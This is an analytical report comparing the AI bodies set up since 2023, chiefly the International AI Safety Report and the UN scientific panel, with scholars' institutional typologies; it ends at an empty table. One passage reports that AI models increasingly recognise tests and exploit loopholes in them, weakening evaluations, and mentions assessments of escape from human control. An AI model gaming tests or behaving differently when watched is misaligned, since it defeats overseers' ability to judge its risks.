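# How the international AI bodies created since 2023 compare with the institutional models scholars proposed

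## The models scholars proposed in 2023 and how to test a body against them

International AI institutions are the organizations, treaty bodies and informal groupings through which governments deal jointly with artificial intelligence. Few existed in early 2023, but governments have since set up several: the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue at the United Nations, a network of government institutes that test advanced AI systems, and a scheme for AI companies to report on their practices to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the second half of 2023, before any of these was in operation, scholars sorted the institutions the world might want into a small number of types, a scheme known as an institutional typology. Comparing the real bodies with these typologies shows which of the scholars' ideas governments have acted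 on.

### An IPCC, an IAEA or a CERN for AI

Much of the discussion in 2023 compared proposed AI bodies to existing international organizations that differ greatly from one another. That spring three cofounders of the AI company OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, and others suggested an IPCC or an ICAO for AI, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) also counted CERN among the favourite comparisons.

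- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, assesses published climate science for 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. Its reports discuss options without telling governments which to choose, as the IPCC (2024) explains in a fact sheet.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes back to 1957, according to UN Geneva's *Monitoring Iran and promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy* (2025). It promotes peaceful nuclear technology. It also verifies, through technical measures called safeguards, that states keep their legal obligation to use nuclear material for peaceful purposes only.
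- The International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO, is a UN agency that dates from 1944. It issues aviation standards and audits whether its 193 member states have the laws and staff to apply them. The audits stop at governments: ICAO does not audit airlines or airports.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It evaluates countries against them and draws up a warning list three times a year, as DNB, the Dutch central bank, describes.
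- CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental scientific collaboration in particle physics.

An analogy to an existing agency can refer to any of several functions. When the OpenAI cofounders invoked the IAEA, they had in mind an authority that could inspect AI systems and restrict their deployment. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, also cited the IAEA, but they wanted an agency that would share AI's benefits with poorer countries as well as manage its dangers. Both readings are fair, since the IAEA spreads nuclear technology as well as policing it. Two people who ask for "an IAEA for AI" may therefore want different institutions, so the names of existing agencies are a poor basis for judging what governments later built.

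### Four models from eight functions

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues began with the work that international governance would need to do, and first asked why AI might need governance across borders. The eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Some of their reasons concern benefits. Many countries lack the resources to use or build advanced systems, and clashing national rules could slow the spread of useful ones. Other reasons concern danger. A system that helps someone design a toxic chemical or a cyberweapon can do harm far from the country that regulates its developer, and states that compete over AI have a motive to regulate lightly.

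The paper derives eight functions from these needs, where a function is a task that an institution performs. It sorts the functions into two groups and then combines them into four models. A model is the set of functions that a typology assigns to one kind of institution. The table shows this scheme and the international efforts that the paper lists as already under way.

| Function | What it involves | Efforts in mid-2023 | Model |
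|---|---|---|---|
| **Research, development and diffusion** | | | |
| Conduct or support AI safety research | Studying dangerous capabilities and unreliable behaviour, and ways to reduce them | None listed | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Furthering a shared international understanding of both | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, International Telecommunication Union | Commission on Frontier AI |
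| Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute and enable access to AI | Providing systems, plus the education and infrastructure needed to use them | None listed | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| **Rulemaking and enforcement** | | | |
| Set safety norms and standards | Guidelines for developing, deploying and regulating AI | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
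| Support implementation of standards | Helping others apply them | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates, licences | None listed | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control AI inputs | Managing or tracking models, data and computing power | Semiconductor export controls | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

Five of the eight functions have no entry beside them. One of the three entries, export controls, is hardly an institution, since it refers to American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on selling certain chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The authors noted two plans, both still exploratory, that might grow into joint safety research: a British taskforce and an American proposal for a multilateral research institute.

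The Commission on Frontier AI is the IPCC-like model. "Frontier" means the most capable systems of the day. Governments would set up the Commission, and it would convene experts to assess questions such as which dangerous capabilities advanced systems might have, or how AI could serve development. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between the experts and policymakers defending national interests. They also wanted broad geographic representation at the top and mostly scientists in the working groups. If legitimacy mattered most, they added, the Commission could have state representatives approve key documents line by line, as the IPCC does.

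The precedents for the Advanced AI Governance Organization are ICAO, the FATF and the IAEA. It would set standards for advanced systems and help countries apply them. The proposal leaves open whether it would also check compliance, a choice that would greatly affect what kind of organization it is. Under the mildest option, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. Under a middle option, an international body would examine whether each country has adopted good rules and sometimes whether it enforces them, as the FATF and ICAO do. Under the strictest option, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them, which is partly analogous to IAEA safeguards.

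The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI and spreads access to it. It most closely resembles Gavi, which funds and bulk-buys vaccines for low-income countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The proposal also includes a second, more speculative purpose. A coalition with powerful and safe technology could offer access as a reward for accepting international rules and use the technology defensively, for example to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

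The AI Safety Project would be a large research effort like CERN or the international fusion project ITER. It would have its own computing power and engineers, and would get access to companies' models through agreements with them. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be an organization of governments. Ho and colleagues thought it should draw on the safety expertise in companies and civil society.

They also thought the models could be combined, and that a Commission and a Safety Project were an obvious pair, since a body that summarizes research could begin to commission it. One real institution can therefore match two models.

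They also scored each function in their typology against four objectives, one of which was managing geopolitical risk, such as an AI race between states. Only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs received a plain "yes" on that objective. Expert consensus, safety research and standard-setting all received a "no". By this scoring, international institutions could successfully perform half the functions in the typology and still do nothing direct about rivalry between the major powers.

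### Seven models from forty-nine proposals

In *International AI Institutions*, a literature review published in September 2023, Maas and Villalobos instead started from existing proposals for new AI institutions, sorting the 49 they gathered into seven models. They matched these models with 35 existing organizations that writers on AI commonly cited as precedents, and with 24 more that those writers had rarely mentioned but that they considered promising, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

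They use "institution" broadly to include formal organizations with a founding charter, such as the World Trade Organization, as well as small treaty secretariats and loose groupings of states like the G7. But their review deals mainly with proposals for new institutions. They also describe other routes governments could take, such as applying existing international law to AI and adapting existing organizations, and warn that states have come to prefer these routes to founding new institutions.

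The 49 proposals that Maas and Villalobos reviewed include the four July models, so their classification shows how the two typologies correspond. They placed the Commission under their first model, the Governance Organization under both the third and fourth, the Safety Project under the sixth and the Collaborative under the seventh.

| Seven-model typology | Defining function | Common examples | Place in the four-model typology |
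|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific consensus-building | Establish agreed knowledge of an issue, without prescribing a response | IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity | Commission on Frontier AI: a close match |
| 2. Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Help states agree on a response, and set informal norms | Conferences of treaty parties, OECD, G7, G20 | No model of its own; the Governance Organization covers the norms but not the political forum |
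| 3. Coordination of policy and regulation | Align national policies and standards, and help states apply them | ICAO, FATF, World Trade Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| 4. Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevent dangerous production, spread or use, by means such as inspections, licences and bans | IAEA, export-control groups | The same Governance Organization, where monitoring is optional |
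| 5. Stabilization and emergency response | Warn of emergencies, coordinate the response, keep relations between states stable | Financial Stability Board, UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction | No model and no function |
| 6. International joint research | Pursue a shared scientific or technical goal | CERN, ITER, International Space Station | AI Safety Project for safety research; the Collaborative for building frontier systems |
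| 7. Distribution of benefits and access | Bring a technology to those who lack it | Gavi, Global Fund, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Emergency response is the clearest gap in the eight functions. None covers warning other countries of an AI accident or organizing a joint response. The seven-model typology includes emergency response, but the reviewers found few proposals for it. The most developed was a "Geotechnology Stability Board", which Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had suggested. The reviewers added precedents of their own, including the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency.

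The second mismatch is easier to miss because both schemes use the word "consensus". Ho and colleagues meant agreement among experts about what AI can do and what might go wrong. Maas and Villalobos used one model for that kind of agreement and another for agreement among governments about what to do. The separation is useful because scientists can agree while governments do nothing, and diplomats can meet every year without settling any scientific questions.

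The typologies also treat enforcement differently. In the four-model typology, one organization writes the rules and may enforce them, while the seven-model typology treats writing and enforcing rules as separate models. Separating them seems closer to how states behave, since many governments that sign up to a shared standard would refuse inspections.

The dispute over joint research is mostly about classification. Maas and Villalobos count both an international laboratory that builds powerful AI and one that studies AI safety as joint research. Ho and colleagues assign safety research to the Project and group building frontier systems with distributing them, reasoning that a coalition might build systems in order to share them.

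The tasks can also be divided in other ways. The Carnegie paper, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex*, divided them into four functions: scientific understanding, norms and standards, access to benefits, and collective security. The UN Advisory Body, the expert group that Guterres convened on AI, drew up another list. Analysts agree fairly well on the tasks but much less on how to divide them, which is a reason to compare real bodies with functions before deciding whose label fits them.

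### Lists of options, not forecasts

The typologies describe possible institutions and contain no predictions to score. Ho and colleagues wrote that their taxonomy "is not exhaustive", and they did not claim that their four bundles were the most promising. They left open whether new or existing organizations should take on the roles, and whether the conditions under which such institutions would help would ever arise. Calling a body "predicted" by a typology can therefore mean only that someone had described the model before the body existed.

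Even that is weak evidence of foresight for the seven-model typology, because the review sorted ideas that were already in circulation. One proposal it covers, for a treaty on emerging technologies, dates from 2013, and the idea of an IPCC for AI had reached heads of government by 2018. The scientific panel on AI that opened years later matched a category that Maas and Villalobos had based partly on official plans for such a panel.

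The models' breadth is also a problem. Between them, the seven models cover talking, studying, coordinating, policing, responding, researching and sharing, and it's hard to think of an international body that does none of these. The reviewers themselves complained that most proposals were vague and did not specify the attributes an institution would need, which makes those proposals easy to match.

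The seven categories could still fail to fit the new bodies, because Maas and Villalobos left out thirteen kinds of organization that people rarely proposed for AI. These include military alliances, international courts, producer cartels like OPEC, relief organizations, and bodies that train officials. If governments had responded to AI mainly with alliances and courts, most of the new bodies would have fallen outside the typology.

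That possibility aside, a match alone is not very informative. Models that no body matches are more informative, because loose categories can't explain the absence of a match. If "enforcement" is defined broadly, for example, an enforcing body should be easier to find, so it is significant if there still isn't one. An institution's form, meaning how it is set up, is also more informative than a bare match, because the typologies are fairly specific about form in places and governments had real choices to make about it.

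The Carnegie paper *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* came nearer to a forecast. According to the paper, the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024, and the likely outcome was a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different members and no hierarchy among them. This could have proved wrong, since states might have settled on one agency. It also affects how to test a body against the models, because if several bodies share one function, each may perform only part of it.

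### The test

The first step in testing a body against a model is to identify the task that defines the model and check whether the body performs it across borders. The second is to compare their form. The order matters because people notice form first. A body can have a secretariat in Geneva, a plenary and 190 members and still not do the job, while a modest informal group may do it well.

Four features of form matter most for AI.

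The first is the legal basis. IAEA safeguards rest on obligations that states have accepted in law. Much of AI governance rests on soft law, meaning written rules or commitments that people are expected to follow but that do not legally bind them. Soft law can still be effective. Many states that are not full members of the FATF adopt its standards because, as Ho and colleagues observe, they see doing so as in their own interest.

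The next point of comparison is membership. The IPCC is open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization. A smaller group moves faster, but it may leave out a country whose companies build frontier systems. If that country ignores the group's safety standard, those systems will not be held to it.

The older precedents help least on access to company information. The IPCC can work from published literature because climate science is largely public. Companies often hold the key data on digital technologies, so critics cited by Maas and Villalobos expected an IPCC-like panel on such technologies to have a far harder time. The Safety Project depends on access even more, since its researchers could not do their work without companies' models.

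The last feature is a body's powers, which can be ranked roughly from self-reporting through country reviews to inspection. It also matters whether those powers apply to governments or companies. ICAO can audit 193 states but not airlines, so an "ICAO for AI" on the same pattern would examine governments but not AI companies.

The comparison then yields one of three grades.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
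| Full fit | An operating body performs the model's defining function internationally and has produced at least one output |
| Partial fit | An operating body performs part of the defining function, or performs it without a form that the model requires |
| No body | No operating international institution performs the defining function |

An institution that has only been announced cannot count as a fit of any kind, and neither can a national regulator, however good. An existing organization with a new task can count, even though the review was mainly about new organizations, because bodies are judged by their function. One typology combines standard-setting with optional monitoring and the other separates them, so the two tasks need separate grades. Otherwise, a body that publishes voluntary guidelines could be mistaken for an AI inspectorate.

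The grades also describe a body only at the time of grading. Maas and Villalobos recount that the IAEA opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading part in non-proliferation after the treaty of 1968 and gained much stronger verification powers only in 1997. It would have graded badly as an enforcement agency in 1960. The same caution applies to grading AI bodies that are two or three years old, although critics of the analogy argue that there may not be forty years to wait with AI.

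### A trial run: the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI is older than both typologies, which makes it a convenient practice case. It began as a plan by Canada and France for an international study group on AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), issued in June 2018, said the group could become a global point of reference for research results and good practice. By December the two governments had named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence* described the planned panel as modelled on the IPCC and set out the hope that it would provide a solid base of facts against which to measure progress, like the one that eventually supported the Paris Agreement.

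The mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published that December, already departed from the IPCC model. The panel was to produce reports and assessments at its members' request, run working groups, and coordinate with the OECD, the G20 and the UN. Its mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI" in line with human rights, inclusion and economic growth, whereas an IPCC takes no position on what should be adopted. The mandate also set no regular cycle of assessments and no procedure for agreeing on findings.

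The modest plan for the body called for a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly conference of experts, with a launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, according to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI*. That month, Nature's *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019) called for the group to be protected from undue influence. The body opened in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, without China as a founding member. It had fifteen founding members, including the United States, India, Japan and the EU, and its stated objective was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", according to Science|Business.

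The first point of comparison is function, and the relevant model is scientific consensus-building, or the Commission on Frontier AI in the four-model typology. The Partnership did some of this work. Ho and colleagues counted the expert reports of its working group on responsible AI among the early efforts to build consensus on AI's opportunities. But expert reports on selected subjects are only part of the function, which is to establish what the relevant scientists collectively know and dispute.

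A joint statement and a mandate established the Partnership, without a treaty. It had fifteen founding members, compared with the IPCC's 195 members. Companies could take part in the work, but the mandate gave the panel no right to see their data or models, and no powers beyond writing, convening and coordinating.

That makes the Partnership, as it stood in mid-2023, a partial fit. A more generous reader could call it a full fit because it operated internationally, published reports and helped people in different countries understand AI better. The answer depends on what counts as building "consensus". If any multinational group of experts that publishes a report builds consensus, then the Partnership has been a full fit since its first report, and every later panel on AI is a duplicate. On the stricter reading, the experts must produce an agreed account of the evidence. This reading has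 some support from inside the Partnership. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was due to co-chair its working group on responsible AI when it opened. Three years later, he and ten co-authors proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, which suggests that he, at least, did not think the Partnership already filled that role.

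## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots and coding assistants that can do many different tasks) and its risks. It is an attempt to provide an agreed account of the evidence, which the Global Partnership on AI had not produced by mid-2023. The report is not based on a treaty or produced by a permanent organization, and governments do not approve its text.

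### From Bletchley Park to a second edition

The International AI Safety Report originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments that attended asked for a shared base of evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who had co-written the four-model typology that July, became the report's chair. The IPCC's reports inspired it, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

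An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second full edition. The two full editions compare as follows.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Experts who contributed | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries that nominated advisers | 30 | 29 |
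| Organizations that nominated advisers | UN, EU, OECD | UN, EU, OECD |
| United States | Among the backers | Declined to back it |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |
| Next summit | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |

The team also published two shorter updates between the editions, in October and November 2025. When the first came out, the writers said AI was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). *International AI Institutions* describes an earlier proposal by Kemp and others for a similar but slower schedule, in which a panel would make a full assessment every three years and quick studies of special issues in between.

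### Who writes the text and who decides

More than thirty people wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then combined the chapters into a full draft and sent it to several groups of readers:

- The Expert Advisory Panel has one member for each of the 29 countries and three organizations that made nominations. China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia are among the countries. The panel gives technical feedback only.
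- The 24 senior advisers are prominent researchers, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu.
- Eighteen companies and about thirty civil society organizations also sent reviewers.

None of these readers can veto a sentence. The writers consider the comments and use those they find appropriate. Bengio has final responsibility. IPCC authors have less freedom because governments must approve their key documents.

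The secretariat organizes the work on the report. Of its fourteen staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work at Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems, and five work at Mila. The British government commissioned the report, according to a press release for the second edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). The British Crown owns the copyright, and Mila credited Britain's science and technology ministry with supporting the first edition. Britain therefore appears to pay most of the cost.

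This procedure addresses a problem that Ho and colleagues raised about their proposed Commission on Frontier AI. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, political interests could shape the findings, because AI has no scientific discipline as robust as climate science to counter them. The report's organizers kept the states' nominees but gave them only an advisory role. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the conclusions. The report carries a disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it or of any individual contributor, including the chair.

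### The United States drops out

The United States backed the report in 2025 through its Department of Commerce, but it is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries. When the second edition appeared, Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but then declined to back the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision.

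Remarks later that month may point to a motive. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. He added that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" held back competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. Kratsios was not talking about the report, which has no governing power, but an administration with these views seems unlikely to want its name on a long survey of AI risks.

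The United States, which has more leading AI developers under its jurisdiction than any other country, no longer endorses the report. This probably did little harm to the contents, since researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT still helped write the 2026 edition, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed it. It does more harm to the report's purpose, which is to give governments a common starting point when they negotiate.

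### A full fit in function with very little form

The International AI Safety Report, written by Bengio's team, fully fits the scientific consensus-building model because it performs that model's defining function internationally and has appeared in two full editions. It surveys a whole field, states how strong the evidence is on each risk and makes no specific policy recommendations.

The disclaimer is the best argument against that grade, because a consensus that no contributor has to accept may not seem like one. But over a hundred experts could not be expected to endorse every sentence of a 220-page document, and the function is to set out what a field knows and disputes, which doesn't require them all to agree. The team also reports a high degree of convergence on the core findings.

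The International AI Safety Report is a looser match for the Commission on Frontier AI, which was to be intergovernmental and to cover AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The report acknowledges the benefits but assesses only the risks.

Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build scientific consensus effectively. They wrote that the pace of change might call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels". The wording is ambiguous, but they most likely meant panels with less institutional structure and less political authority. The report fits that description. However, they gave the idea only one sentence at the end of their assessment, and they didn't say who would host such a panel, pay for it or choose its members.

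### Writing about risks before the evidence is in

The same paper warned that any assessment of advanced AI would have too little research to review. For comparison, it noted that 234 scientists from 66 states had drawn on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. Roberts, a critic cited in *International AI Institutions*, pointed out that almost two decades of multilateral climate assessments had preceded the IPCC. Maas and Villalobos feared that without decisive evidence an AI panel might add to disputes among researchers instead of settling them.

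Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have solid data on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory for others, especially risks from systems that do not exist yet. They call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

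The International AI Safety Report says that general-purpose AI can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. However, an attacker would also need materials, and the report says it remains difficult to judge how much of a barrier that still is. The test results therefore fall well short of showing that an amateur could build a weapon with these models.

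Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those that AI replaces, while others expect widespread automation to cut employment and wages significantly. The International AI Safety Report presents both positions without choosing between them. It then gives the early data, which showed no effect on total employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. This is a sensible way to report an unresolved dispute, but both sides can read the same data as support.

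The team used new work by other organizations to consider how AI might develop. The OECD developed four scenarios for progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to an acceleration in which AI speeds up AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions, helped with forecasts. Ho and colleagues had suggested that a commission might need to stimulate research as well as summarize it, and this new work is a modest example. But the scenarios range so widely that they rule out very little. Bengio says governments and businesses should prepare for all the plausible ones, which is reasonable but would be expensive.

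Even a measured result can be hard to summarize. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The press release from the Office of the Chair referred to tasks of "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, since an agent that reliably completes short tasks may sometimes finish much longer ones, but a minister who read only the press release would get a more dramatic picture.

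Some of the evidence may also be getting less reliable. AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so an evaluation before release could miss a dangerous capability. Climate scientists do not have this problem, because the climate does not behave differently when it is measured. The testing problem bears on one of the edition's more reassuring findings, that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. The report based that judgement on evidence published before December 2025, and added that systems were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

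### What the writers can learn from companies

The report synthesizes existing research, so it relies mainly on what companies and outside researchers publish. The companies' material includes test results, security analyses and safety frameworks, which set out their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

Developers also see the draft before publication. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, but no Chinese developer was. Reviewers can correct mistakes and point to evidence the writers missed. The review procedure does not require companies to share unpublished data, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

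The International AI Safety Report concludes, partly from security analyses by AI companies, that criminals and state-associated groups are using AI in their cyber operations. A company is best placed to see how people misuse its own product, but it also decides which cases to publish. Outsiders therefore know that such attacks happen but have no good way to estimate how many go unreported.

Two earlier proposals would have gone further. According to *International AI Institutions*, Bak-Coleman and others wanted a panel with the leverage to persuade companies to share key data. Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory that would publish an annual report and keep a standardized database of AI incidents and a register of the most important systems. The International AI Safety Report resembles the observatory's annual report, but it has no such database or register to supply it with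 facts.

The AI Security Institute, which hosts the report's secretariat, tests some models before release, but this testing is separate from the writers' work. The institute's access to models also depends on developers and their governments. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, and reversed that request in October 2026, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

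### Narrow scope, a British host and a loose mandate

The second edition can be criticized for covering less than the first. Bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage affect many people now, while some of the risks that remain in the report may never materialize. For poorer countries, the most pressing problem may be access to AI. The edition estimates that AI adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword, India's technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw argued that safety for the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data.

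The writers defend the report's narrower scope by arguing that governments most need help where scientific understanding is weakest, and that other assessments, including the UN's new scientific panel, can cover the broader effects. In February 2026 this argument relied partly on future work, because the UN panel had not yet published anything. It became more convincing in July, when the panel released a preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes it as covering subjects including human rights, culture, the economy and child safety. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, which should help the two bodies avoid duplicating work but makes both depend on one person's time and judgement.

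They could still leave some subjects uncovered. Speaking as a researcher and not as chair, Bengio told Transformer that he worried about companies using AI to create monopolies and politicians using it to tighten their hold on power. He thought these issues deserved more attention. The edition he had just published has no separate section on either.

The report's dependence on Britain is a different kind of weakness. The British government commissioned the report, houses most of its secretariat, owns the copyright, and runs an institute with its own views on AI risk. There is good reason to doubt that this skewed the contents, since the writers had full discretion over the text and advisers nominated by 28 other countries could see how they used it. But the report's survival still depends on Britain. The second edition came out without American backing because the United States had not helped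 run the report. If Britain lost interest, Mila or another government would have to take over most of the work.

The mandate is also vague. In his foreword, Bengio traces it to the world leaders who met at Bletchley Park, but according to the press release, the British government commissioned the report. Both accounts are accurate, but a summit has no standing body that could renew the mandate, settle a dispute about scope or appoint the next chair. The advantage is speed. The first edition came out less than fifteen months after the summit, and the team could add updates and narrow the scope without asking 30 governments to vote. The trade-off seems worthwhile because AI changes so quickly, at least while someone is willing to host the work.

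### How governments have used it

Governments have paid attention to the report. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the second edition. At the New Delhi summit, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of the AI Security Institute, Adam Beaumont, discussed its findings with Bengio in a public session (summarized in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). The Australian Department of Industry's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, last updated in June 2026, presents the findings to the Australian public and names the country's adviser, Liming Zhu of the national science agency.

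All of this is evidence that people read the report. Evidence of influence on policy would be a law, budget or negotiating position that a government changed because of the findings, and neither the forewords nor the summit session gives an example. Such influence is hard to trace because the report makes no specific recommendations that a minister could adopt or reject. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties to emerge from the New Delhi summit, but hoped it would help countries coordinate informally.

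## The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel) has a mandate from a standing body of governments. In September 2024, UN member states agreed to create the Panel as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. The General Assembly set the Panel's rules in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

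### Who sits on the Panel and what they may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets the Panel's rules. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and propose 40 names, considering expertise alongside region, gender and a country's level of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first Panel, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026).

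Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The rule is fairly light, since it neither bars anyone for having an interest nor requires the UN to publish the disclosures, although the Assembly wanted donations to the Panel made public. Some members come from private companies, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, so outsiders have good reason to want to see what those members declared.

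The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel must produce one report synthesizing existing research each year and can add shorter thematic briefs. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance that the same resolution created.

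The Assembly requires the Panel's annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and bars the Panel from dealing with AI for military purposes. The preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) therefore leaves out lethal autonomous weapons. It also excludes malicious military uses of chemical and biological technology, though it considers malicious use by terrorists and other non-state actors. The boundary is awkward because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. The Panel can assess that capability but not its military use, so it cannot examine much of the AI rivalry between states.

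The Panel depends on voluntary contributions, and its future is not assured. The General Assembly told the UN to support the Panel from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and a philanthropic fund, the Omidyar Network Fund, helped pay for the first report, and the secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without such donors. At its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel, although the current members' terms run until February 2029.

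### 117 votes to 2

The UN General Assembly's records show that it adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. On 12 February 2026, it appointed the members by a recorded vote, which the United States had requested. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend a regulation, so her objection, taken literally, describes it poorly.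 But the work of scientific panels can help lead to rules. Governments signed the UN climate convention two years after the IPCC's first assessment, so a government that wants no global rules on AI has some reason to object early.

Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about one expert, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not vote against that expert alone.

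America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. China made a mild attempt to influence what the scientists would study, asking the Panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Britain asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

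Two Americans serve on the Panel, although their government voted against it. China and Germany also have two members each, and each of the other 34 members comes from a different country.

### A report in three months

The members first met in March 2026 and had to deliver a report by the start of July. Bengio described the process at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members divided the field into seven subjects and formed a working group for each. They ranked the groups and joined the ones that suited their expertise. Anyone could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. After a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, volunteers from all seven groups formed a small editorial team to make urgent decisions. The Panel held more than 60 online meetings. Three staff members from United Nations University helped with editing and drafting,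 and answered to the Panel on matters of substance.

The seven subjects became the seven domains of the preliminary report. Each row of the table gives one example of what the members reported on a subject.

| Domain | Example from the preliminary report |
|---|---|
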